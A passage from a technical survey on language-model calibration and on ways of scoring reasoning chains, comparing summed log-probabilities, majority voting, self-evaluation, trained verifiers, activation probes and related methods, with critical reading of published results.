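Researchers have known for several years that post-training can worsen calibration. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found good calibration in one family of pretrained models. According to Plaut and colleagues, they also looked briefly at one fine-tuned model, which was quite miscalibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that training on human preferences made GPT-4's calibration worse, as documented in OpenAI's technical report (2023). They also reviewed the published reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

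The type of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good responses, both trained with the next-token penalty, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with a different objective on preferences between pairs of responses, was clearly miscalibrated.

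Training that rewards only correct final answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot determine which of two answers is correct, but the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Sampling them in those proportions makes the model right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while always giving the first makes it right 60% of the time, so the reward favours putting all the probability on the first. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for reward can in practice concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration has to be trained for, because a reward for correctness does not produce it.

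The same training can still improve the ranking of paths. A path's new summed log-probability is the old one plus $r/\beta$ and a constant, by the formula for post-training given earlier. With a reward of 1 for correct paths, 0 for incorrect ones, and $\beta=0.25$, every correct path's summed log-probability rises by 4 relative to every incorrect one's. If correct paths had 60% of the probability before, they have 98.8% afterwards. This improves both accuracy and ranking on the training questions. On a new question, however, the model has only learned what rewarded solutions tend to look like, so a wrong path that resembles them can receive a similar bonus. The relative gain for correct paths may be why Zenn and Geiping found stronger correlations between probability and correctness in post-trained models, even though such models are often overconfident.

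Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B during this type of training, with its long reasoning mode switched off. The model's average confidence in its own responses rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define confidence as the product of a response's token probabilities, but the values imply that they averaged over tokens, because a 1,000-token response with a product of 0.88 would need an average token probability of about 0.9999. If they did average over tokens, the summed log-probability of a 1,000-token response rose from about −128 to −20.

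The next table gives their results for this token-based confidence before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7 → 90.4 | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5 → 42.5 | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 → 29.2 | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2 → 76.1 | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
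| AMC 2024 | 49.4 → 63.9 | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.759 → 0.693 |

The ECE fell on all five benchmarks after the training, probably because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, which narrows the gap between them. Discrimination got slightly worse on four of the five. Ma and colleagues conclude that the training makes calibration worse, based on a second measure that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. By definition this measure can't be larger than the ECE, but in many rows it is, so it is hard to rely on.

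The confidence figures don't fit the table either. If confidence was above 0.98 on AIME 2024 and accuracy was 42.5%, the ECE would be at least 0.555, because it is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The confidence figures may come from other questions or a differently defined score. The study is good evidence that the model stayed badly overconfident on hard problems, but not that its calibration deteriorated.

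Ma and colleagues also argue from theory that a model trained only for correctness ends up putting all its probability on a single correct path. That would maximise the reward, but so would spreading the probability over every correct path, so the objective doesn't require the model to settle on one.

To fix this, they have the model state its confidence after the answer and train those few tokens with a separate reward. On AIME 2024 the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.188 and an AUROC of 0.914, with almost no loss of accuracy. The calibration reward does not apply to the reasoning tokens, so it does not make their summed log-probability a better score.

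### Estimation error and model error

A model's probability for an answer can be wrong in two ways. The model itself may put its probability in the wrong place, or the estimate of that probability may be poor because it rests on few samples. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two. Let $p$ be the model's true probability for an answer, $\hat p$ an unbiased estimate of it, and $c$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

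$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-c)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{model error}}.$$

In majority voting, $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ samples that reach the answer, and the estimation error is $p(1-p)/n$. For a correct answer with $p=0.6$, the estimation error falls from 0.024 with 10 samples to 0.006 with 40, but the model error stays at 0.16 regardless of $n$. If the answer with $p=0.6$ is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

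The model computes the exact probability of each path it writes, so that probability has no estimation error. But it is a poor stand-in for the chance that the answer is correct, so the model error is large. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches by adding up the probabilities of all the distinct sampled paths that reach the same answer.

In theory, this can estimate an answer's probability much faster than counting votes. The advantage depends on how many paths share the probability. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over $k$ paths. After $n$ samples, the expected share of that probability in the sampled paths is

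$$1-\Big(1-\frac{0.6}{k}\Big)^{n}.$$

With 64 samples, the share is 98% if $k$ is 10 but only 4% if $k$ is 1,000. The five-rule proof discussed earlier had 1,024 versions, and a page of mathematics has far more, so for real solutions the samples miss nearly all of the probability.

The full method, called RPC, also discards improbable candidates. In the theoretical version, it drops every answer whose pooled probability is below a threshold. The ideal threshold is the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance. In practice, RPC fits two overlapping distributions to the probabilities of a question's sampled paths and removes the paths that more likely belong to the lower one. It always keeps paths with at least average probability, so a bad fit cannot remove too many.

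### A confidence that hardly changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on InternLM2-Math-Plus, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 64 samples per question on MATH and 128 on the other benchmarks. "Perplexity" in the table means choosing the path with the highest probability. Accuracy and ECE are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Perplexity: accuracy | ECE | Voting: accuracy | ECE | RPC: accuracy | ECE |
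|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.0 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 6.7 | 52.0 | 6.4 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.4 | 67.7 | 28.3 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3 | 86.9 | 11.1 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 6.0 | 89.0 | 9.4 | 14.4 | 9.7 | 14.3 |

The same model produced all these numbers, so the gap on MATH between ECEs of 49.0 and 6.7 comes from how the methods measure confidence. Vote shares, unlike the probability of the best path, estimate the probability of an answer.

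For the perplexity method, accuracy and ECE add up to between 94 and 96 on every benchmark, a pattern Zhou and colleagues do not comment on. If the score is overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must be about 95% on all four benchmarks, even though accuracy falls from 47% to 6%. In that case, the probability of the selected path barely changes with the difficulty of the problems.

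A confidence near 95% also implies that the experiments used a per-token average, although the theory uses the probability of the whole path, which is far smaller. If RPC pools these averages, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to an unweighted vote, as Wang and colleagues found for their normalized weights.

Consistent with this reading, most of RPC's benefit seems to come from discarding improbable paths rather than from weighting the others. Without pruning, pooling needed as many samples as voting to match voting's best result on two of the four benchmarks. With pruning, RPC matched it with 50% to 71% fewer samples on every benchmark. On DeepSeekMath-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, RPC beat voting by at most 0.6 points on the same four benchmarks.

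Perplexity sometimes beats voting. With 16 samples from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, it beat voting by 60.0% to 57.2% on MathOdyssey and by 72.9% to 70.4% on AIME. The two methods were within 0.3 points of each other on the other two benchmarks. In these tests, the score covered only the response that follows the reasoning trace. RPC did best on all four benchmarks, reaching 76.5% on AIME.

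### Switching reasoning on makes wrong answers agree

Vote shares are better calibrated than path probabilities in these experiments, but voting works best when wrong answers scatter. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi examined whether reasoning changes how widely they scatter by comparing Qwen3's answers with its reasoning mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training or size cannot explain the results.

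The study covers Qwen3 8B and 32B in both modes, two Olmo 3 reasoning models, and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If four of five wrong answers are "12" and the fifth is "15", 12 of the 20 ordered pairs match, so the probability is 0.6. The table shows the averages for Qwen3.

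| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning on (339) than with it off (522). On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it used the same options in both modes, but its errors were more concentrated with reasoning on.

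The increase could arise because the model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two averages cover different and perhaps harder problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the increase appeared in all nine cases with enough data. Only seven problems qualified for AMC at 32 billion parameters, where the increase in the table is largest. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single figure because several of the individual differences are too uncertain to rely on alone, although the ten comparisons share models and problems.

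Despite this, voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH-500 across all eight models, both with reasoning and without. Althoubi explains that reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to outvote but also leaves fewer of them. Voting is at risk mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are correct, and switching reasoning on reduced the average share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%.

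Agreement between samples became a slightly worse guide to correctness when the models used reasoning. Its AUROC across questions for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks together. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A large majority for one answer is weaker evidence of correctness when the model's mistakes also tend to agree.

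### When confidence in the answer counts against it

Althoubi also fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including agreement between samples, output length and the log-probability of the answer's tokens. This log-probability covers only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. The table shows its weight in the formula.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
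| Qwen3-8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

At 8 billion parameters, the weight on confidence in the final answer is positive with reasoning off and negative with reasoning on. A negative weight means that a more confident answer lowers the predicted chance that it is correct. At 32 billion parameters, the weight is negative in both modes. It is also negative for both Olmo 3 reasoning models, but positive for both Gemma 3 models.

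Althoubi suggests that the reasoning in a chain determines the answer before the model states it. Once the reasoning has reached a total of 46, the model will almost certainly write "46" as its final answer, whether or not the calculation was right. The answer's probability then measures how strongly the preceding reasoning determines it.

Each weight measures what the log-probability adds once the formula includes the other five signals. A negative weight means that confident answers are wrong more often among answers with similar agreement, length and other signals, but not necessarily overall. Each weight also comes from a single fit without a margin of error, so the reversal at 8 billion parameters could be partly due to chance.

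Fitted formulas of this kind also lose their calibration more easily than their ability to rank answers. When Althoubi fitted one on the Gemma models and applied it to the Olmo models, its AUROC was 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a formula fitted on Olmo, but its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the Olmo formula. An engineer could still use the Gemma formula to rank Olmo's answers, but a fixed cut-off chosen on one family would be badly placed on the other.

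### 280 attempts to improve a vote

If confidence contained useful information beyond the votes, giving confident samples more weight should help. Althoubi tested seven weighting schemes, six based on single signals and one on the fitted formula, on all eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than plain majority voting. Without the correction, only five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

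The weights may still contain some information. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so most of the tests had very few cases that could reveal a difference in accuracy. In the roughly 1,000 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if that advantage is real, it raises accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points because the two methods so rarely disagree.

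Althoubi also used only eight samples per problem, and every scheme kept all eight. DeepConf and RPC both gained from discarding low-scoring paths, and for DeepConf, weighting alone added nothing on average. Confidence may therefore be more useful for rejecting a few very improbable paths than for weighting the rest, but Althoubi's experiments did not test this.

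## What is added to the summed score or used instead

Some researchers combine the summed log-probability with a second signal. Others keep the search but replace the sum with another score, as Dalal and colleagues did with their process reward model. The methods differ mainly in where the extra information comes from.

### The model's judgement of its own steps

Xie and colleagues have the model grade each step it writes. The model reads the question and the steps so far, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the newest step is correct. The probability it gives to the option "correct" is the step's self-evaluation score, $C$. The search ranks prefixes by

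$$\log E(s_1,\dots,s_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(1-\lambda)\log P(s_t\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})+\lambda\log C(s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is a step and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\lambda=0$ this is the summed log-probability again. Xie and colleagues used 0.5. Suppose one candidate step has a probability of 0.4 and a self-evaluation score of 0.3, and another has 0.2 and 0.9. The first is more probable, but the second has the higher combined score, by 0.42 to 0.35.

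When the search is meant to end with several chains, it draws $k$ prefixes at random, with weights proportional to $\exp(E/\tau)$, instead of keeping the top $k$. A correct prefix that ranks just below the cut can then survive. This relaxes the third premise, that the correct path must rank high enough every time. For programs, $\tau$ starts at 0.5 and halves at every step. It has to shrink because $E$ is a product that gets smaller as the chain grows. If two prefixes have scores of 0.04 and 0.01, a draw at $\tau=0.5$ picks the higher-scoring one only 51.5% of the time. After four halvings, it does so 72% of the time.

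The most informative test is an ablation on GSM8K, in which OpenAI's Codex wrote each solution as a short Python program and the search pruned strictly. A single program without any search was right 72.0% of the time. Searching by self-evaluation alone gave 74.5%, by the model's generation probability alone 77.1%, and by both 80.2%. Generation probability therefore helped more than self-evaluation, and this is one of the better published results for pruning by probability. Programs may suit this method because they leave less freedom in wording than prose. But plain majority voting reached 80.4% with about a quarter of the tokens. The version of the search that samples its prefixes and ends with a vote reached 85.5%, but it used 550,000 tokens per question, 74 times as many as plain voting.

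Xie and colleagues also ran a version of the search that used less compute, on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and with the same token budget as majority voting. The search did better on all five arithmetic benchmarks, by 0.8 to 5.9 points. On GSM8K it scored 46.1%, and majority voting scored 41.8%. On two commonsense benchmarks the search was 0.4 points worse. Much of the search's accuracy comes from the vote at the end. In a run with ten prefixes on GSM8K, voting among them gave 42.8%, while the single best chain gave 35.7%.

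Self-evaluation search did less well in later tests. On GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Zhu and colleagues found that it got 21.8%, about the same as greedy decoding. Adding a vote at the end raised this to 24.2%, but plain voting got 28.1%. With ChatGPT, it got 71.3%, compared with 68.8% for greedy decoding, but with a vote it got 74.7%, compared with 81.3% for plain voting. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried it on five text benchmarks with three sizes of Llama 2. Compared with a single chain of thought, average accuracy rose by 2.0 points for the smallest model, fell by 0.6 for the middle one and hardly changed for the largest. This retest is weak because it considered only three candidates per step, while Xie and colleagues had used 16 in their main experiments.

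Self-evaluation addresses the second premise, that more probable paths are more often correct, by adding the model's own estimate of correctness. How much this helps depends on how well the model can detect its own mistakes. It does not address the first premise, because $\log P$ is still a sum over tokens and so penalises long steps.

### A verifier trained on corrupted steps

Deductive Beam Search, the method of Zhu and colleagues, ignores the model's probabilities when it ranks prefixes. A small separate model, the verifier $f$, estimates whether a step follows from the question and the steps before it, and the search multiplies these estimates:

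$$S(r_1,\dots,r_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}f(r_i\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

Zhu and colleagues trained the verifier without human labels. They took correct solutions to arithmetic problems and spoiled individual steps by swapping a number, moving a later step forward, or inserting a step from an unrelated problem. The verifier learned to score the original step above the spoiled ones. For a second round of training, they had Llama 2 write ten candidate steps at a time and used the ones the verifier scored low, which were likely mistakes, as harder examples.

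In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Greedy decoding produced a chain that starts by multiplying 3 by 7 to get 21 sprints. The verifier gave this step 0.01 and the next one 0.50, so the chain scores about 0.005. The four steps of the correct chain scored between 0.83 and 0.998, for a product of 0.75. The mistake reduces the score only once, as it does with log-probability, but by a factor of 100, which later steps can hardly make up.

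Zhu and colleagues compared the verifier's score with the model's own confidence on finished greedy solutions from ChatGPT. The model's confidence was 4% higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, and the verifier's score was 17% higher. The comparison was across different questions, so question difficulty may contribute to both gaps.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K with five prefixes and ten candidates per prefix.

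| Model | Greedy decoding | Majority voting | Verifier search, best chain | Verifier search with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 22.0 | 28.1 | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 35.6 | 42.0 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 41.7 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 67.6 |
| ChatGPT | 68.8 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 83.5 |

The best chain from the search scores higher than plain majority voting for the two weaker models but lower for the two stronger ones. Voting among the search's chains scores higher than plain majority voting for all four models, by 2.2 to 4.0 points. For the smallest model, however, the search generated about twice as many tokens as voting over ten chains. With a single prefix, the search generated 29% fewer tokens than voting and scored 29.3%, which is 1.3 points higher, or about 17 more questions correct.

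A verifier makes the first premise easier to satisfy because it scores each step as a whole, so a wordy step isn't penalized for every extra token. The number of steps still matters, since the product of ten scores of 0.95 is 0.60 and the product of five is 0.77. The third premise must also still hold. When Zhu and colleagues mixed a correct human-written step with nine steps from Llama 2, the verifier ranked the human one first 41% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time. If a search kept the top five steps at each of five stages, a path that depended on one such step at every stage would survive only 47% of the time. Real searches lose the correct path less often than this because several of the candidates are often correct.

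### Reading confidence from the model's activations

Chen and colleagues look for evidence of mistakes inside the model, in its attention heads, the components of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained a small classifier to tell correct statements from incorrect ones using the head's activations at the last token. The classifiers for some heads reached up to 85% accuracy on reasoning steps. A single linear layer then turns the activations of the best heads into a confidence $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

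They tested the predictor on Llama 2, using questions each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer, so question difficulty can't inflate the AUROC. The table gives the AUROCs for the 13-billion-parameter version. In the middle column, the model judges whether the answer is true.

| Dataset | Mean token probability | Model's own judgement | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.949 | 0.848 | 0.937 |
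| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.422 | 0.891 |
| WikiQA | 0.678 | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.480 | 0.510 | 0.907 |

Plain token probability does slightly better than the trained predictor on school science questions, but no better than chance on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The model's own judgement is at or below chance on two of the datasets, which may help explain why retests of self-evaluation search were disappointing.

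The predictor's high values need some caution, because it learned from other questions in the same datasets and could have picked up how their wrong answers tend to read. The training data for reasoning steps has a similar weakness. For arithmetic, the correct steps came from GSM8K and GPT-4o wrote the incorrect ones, so a predictor could score well partly by recognising GPT-4o's style.

In the search, the model proposes three candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the highest

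$$\lambda\,\beta+(1-\lambda)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(x_k\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, the $x_k$ are those tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Each token's probability also takes the earlier steps into account. The second term is the exponential of the candidate's mean log-probability. Averaged over five text benchmarks, the search scored 53.3%, 58.7% and 71.5% with the three sizes of Llama 2, compared with 52.7%, 57.2% and 70.6% for majority voting. But the vote had only three chains, which is too few for voting to do much. With two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the search led the best alternative by 0.9 and 0.2 points.

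Choosing among the three candidates at random reduced accuracy in most cases, for instance from 55.7% to 51.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The selection therefore matters, but Chen and colleagues did not test either half of the score alone. The method also does little to make the third premise hold, because it keeps only one prefix at a time and a single wrong choice discards the correct path.

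### Copying the most promising chains

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, apply a trained scorer to much longer chains. Their system, Gambit, runs 256 chains at once. At the end of each paragraph, a small neural network $f$ reads the model's hidden state $h$, the internal values from which it computes the next token, and estimates whether the chain will succeed. A chain's score is the average over its $n$ paragraphs so far:

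$$\bar s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}f(h_j).$$

At regular intervals, Gambit deletes the 16 lowest-scoring chains and starts 16 new ones from copies of the best prefixes. It can copy a chain only after that chain has generated 12,000 tokens of its own, because scores for early reasoning are unreliable. At the end, Gambit takes a vote across the finished chains, with weights based on their scores.

This design depends less on the third premise than ordinary beam search does, because each round removes only a sixteenth of the pool and a correct chain is lost only if it ranks near the bottom. Averaging over many paragraphs also makes the fourth premise, that the search doesn't mainly select noise, somewhat more likely to hold. The second premise is still needed, but it now applies to the scorer's estimates instead of the language model's probabilities.

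Yang and colleagues tested Gambit with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of competition problems and on GPQA-Diamond. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, Gambit was more accurate than majority voting over 256 chains and generated 20% to 69% fewer tokens. The largest gain in accuracy was on the 2024 HMMT problems with Qwen3-4B, from 50.8% to 65.0%, but many of the other gains were under two points. The token savings are harder to interpret because the accuracy of voting often levels off well before 256 chains, so voting could also save tokens by stopping earlier.

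They also replaced the simple scorer, which scores each paragraph alone, with one that also uses all the earlier paragraphs. The comparison includes STEP, an earlier method that deletes weak chains without starting new ones. The table shows the reported accuracies averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Majority voting | STEP, simple scorer | STEP, sequence scorer | Gambit, simple scorer | Gambit, sequence scorer |
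|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.9 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.5 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 74.6 |

Changing the scorer raised Gambit's average by 1.7 points for one model and lowered it by 1.6 for the other, while STEP's average changed by less than a point each time. This would make sense if copying magnifies both the strengths and the faults of the scorer, since a deletion rule can only remove chains, but Gambit fills the pool with descendants of high-scoring chains. The differences are uncertain because there were so few problems, and the more elaborate scorer was not reliably better.

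Copying helped on a 2025 AIME problem that asks for the expected number of regions when two diameters and 25 random chords divide a disk. The answer is 204. One high-scoring chain calculated that the lines add 203 regions and gave 203 as its answer, leaving out the one region the disk starts with. Gambit had copied this chain earlier, after about 31,000 tokens. The copy continued for another 3,649 tokens, tested the calculation on a smaller case, found the missing region and answered 204. The two chains had nearly identical scores, 0.610 and 0.632, so the scorer had not detected the mistake. It had identified a prefix worth continuing, and the second attempt at finishing it was correct.

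Only 42 of the 256 finished chains answered 204, but that answer won the weighted vote with a total weight of 24.0, against 21.8 for the runner-up. Majority voting over 512 independent chains failed on the same problem because only 34 chains reached 204, while 90 gave the same wrong answer. Copying chains could equally well multiply a wrong answer, because chains that share a prefix share its mistakes and their votes are no longer independent.

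### Adding confidence in the final answer

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, keep the summed log-probability and add a term for the answer. PiCSAR is a form of best-of-N, so the third premise doesn't apply. After a chain $r$ ends in an answer $y$, the model reads the chain again with an instruction $a$ to state the final answer. The score is

$$S(r,y)=\log P(r\mid q)+\log P(y\mid q,r,a).$$

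Leang and colleagues describe the two terms as complementary, with the first measuring how plausible the reasoning is and the second how certain the model is of its conclusion. Their detailed results can be used to compare how much each term contributes. The first four rows of the table show averages over five models without long reasoning, and the rows for AIME 2024 and 2025 show averages over three reasoning models. All the methods choose from six chains, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

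| Benchmark | Majority voting | Reasoning, sum | Reasoning, mean | Answer alone | PiCSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 90.9 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| GSM8K | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.1 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME | 48.8 | 56.3 | 49.3 | 53.1 | 57.3 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, adding the answer term to the summed log-probability of the reasoning, as PiCSAR does, improves results by at most a point. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer term alone does better than either the reasoning sum alone or the two combined.

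This is largely because the reasoning term varies much more than the answer term. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the reasoning term averages −46 for correct chains and −67 for incorrect ones, while the answer term averages −4.2 and −5.8. The reasoning term therefore usually settles the ranking, and the answer term matters only when two chains are close. This could also explain why accuracy hardly changed when a different and often much smaller model computed the answer term, since replacing a term that rarely decides the ranking would make little difference. Leang and colleagues infer from the same result that confidence in the answer measures whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning, and that this holds across models, but accuracy would hardly change even if they were wrong.

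Length explains much of what the reasoning term contributes on AIME. Dividing the term by the number of tokens reduces accuracy from 56.3% to 49.3%, slightly below the 50.1% from choosing a chain at random. Leang and colleagues report that wrong answers from one reasoning model on AIME 2025 averaged 15,761 tokens and correct ones 5,651. They consider the preference for short chains desirable because long ones often go in circles. That may be a good practical rule for these models, but it means the sum could be acting as a measure of length. They did not compare PiCSAR with choosing the shortest of the six chains, which would need no extra computation.

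The PiCSAR paper also tested a version, PiCSAR-N, that averages the reasoning term but not the answer term, and concluded that neither PiCSAR nor PiCSAR-N is consistently better. The published figures are too unreliable to show which is better. The reported 89.67% on MATH500 exceeds the 84.00% of problems for which any of the six chains was correct, and parts of two rows repeat figures that belong to other models.

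Majority voting did unusually badly here, so the comparison with it also needs care. On AIME, voting was less accurate than a single random chain. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a vote over 32 chains scored 50.1%, about the same as greedy decoding, whereas voting adds several points in most other experiments. The vote may have counted equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as different. The comparison with two trained reward models may be sounder. Choosing among chains from four models on MATH500, PiCSAR averaged 64.5% and the reward models averaged 65.0% and 65.7%.

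PiCSAR therefore leaves the first premise unchanged, and on some benchmarks it benefits from the distortion. The answer term should help with the second premise, but only to the extent that confidence in an answer reflects more than the reasoning that led to it. Althoubi's experiments suggest that this confidence often reflects only that reasoning.

### Scoring only the results

CER (2025) scores only a chain's intermediate results. This excludes most of the wording, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing paths. In the hunter problem, the score would depend on numbers such as 9, 12, 21 and 46 but not on the sentences around them. As with the sum, a mistake lowers the score mainly where it occurs.

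CoT-decoding measures confidence in the answer by the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.90 and "6" 0.05, the gap is 0.85. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.45, the gap is 0.05, though "5" is still the first choice. The gap shows when a second token is nearly as probable as the first, which a token's own log-probability shows only indirectly. GCoT-decoding (2026) also uses this gap, with a factor that favours longer reasoning.

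That factor has the opposite effect to PiCSAR's sum, and which is right depends on the model. Favouring length makes sense when a model sometimes skips the reasoning and gives a short response, as GPT-3.5 did in experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues. It would probably make the ranking worse for reasoning models, whose wrong chains tend to be the longest.

### Pruning by several signals at once

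KAPPA (2025) prunes by several signals instead of one. In principle this addresses the fourth premise, because accidents that affect one signal may not affect another. The benefit depends on how closely the signals are related. If $m$ signals have errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}}.$$

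If each signal has noise with standard deviation σ, averaging three independent signals reduces it to 0.58σ. If the signals have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging three reduces it only to 0.93σ, and adding more can never bring it below 0.89σ. If each signal separates correct from wrong candidates by two standard deviations, the formula for the largest useful pool gives about 8 candidates for one signal, 11 for three signals with a correlation of 0.8, and 404 for three independent signals.

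Signals computed from the same next-token distributions, such as entropy and the top token's probability, are likely to be closely related. A trained verifier or a second reading of the step adds different information. The ablation by Xie and colleagues is consistent with this: combining the generation probability with the model's judgement worked better than using either alone.

### Cost, access and fair comparison

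The methods with published comparisons against majority voting differ in what they need from the model and in how strong those comparisons are.

| Method | Extra computation | Access needed | Comparison with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation search | The model grades every candidate step | Log-probabilities | Similar token budgets; better on arithmetic, slightly worse on commonsense |
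| Deductive Beam Search | A small verifier scores every candidate | Text only | Slightly better with fewer tokens, for one model |
| Activation predictor | One linear layer | Internal activations and log-probabilities | Three candidates per step against three votes |
| Gambit | A small network, under 1% of running time in one test | Hidden states | Better with fewer tokens, against a fixed 256 votes |
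| PiCSAR | One more reading of each chain | Log-probabilities | Same number of chains, but voting was unusually weak |

All the search methods must also be able to restart the model from a prefix they choose. Deductive Beam Search requires the least beyond that, and Zhu and colleagues could run it on ChatGPT. It could in principle check the visible steps of a commercial model that returns no log-probabilities, though not its hidden reasoning. Gambit and the activation predictor need the model's internal values, so people outside the companies that own the strongest models can use them only on models with open weights. The scorers in both methods also need retraining for each new model, whereas PiCSAR and self-evaluation need no training.
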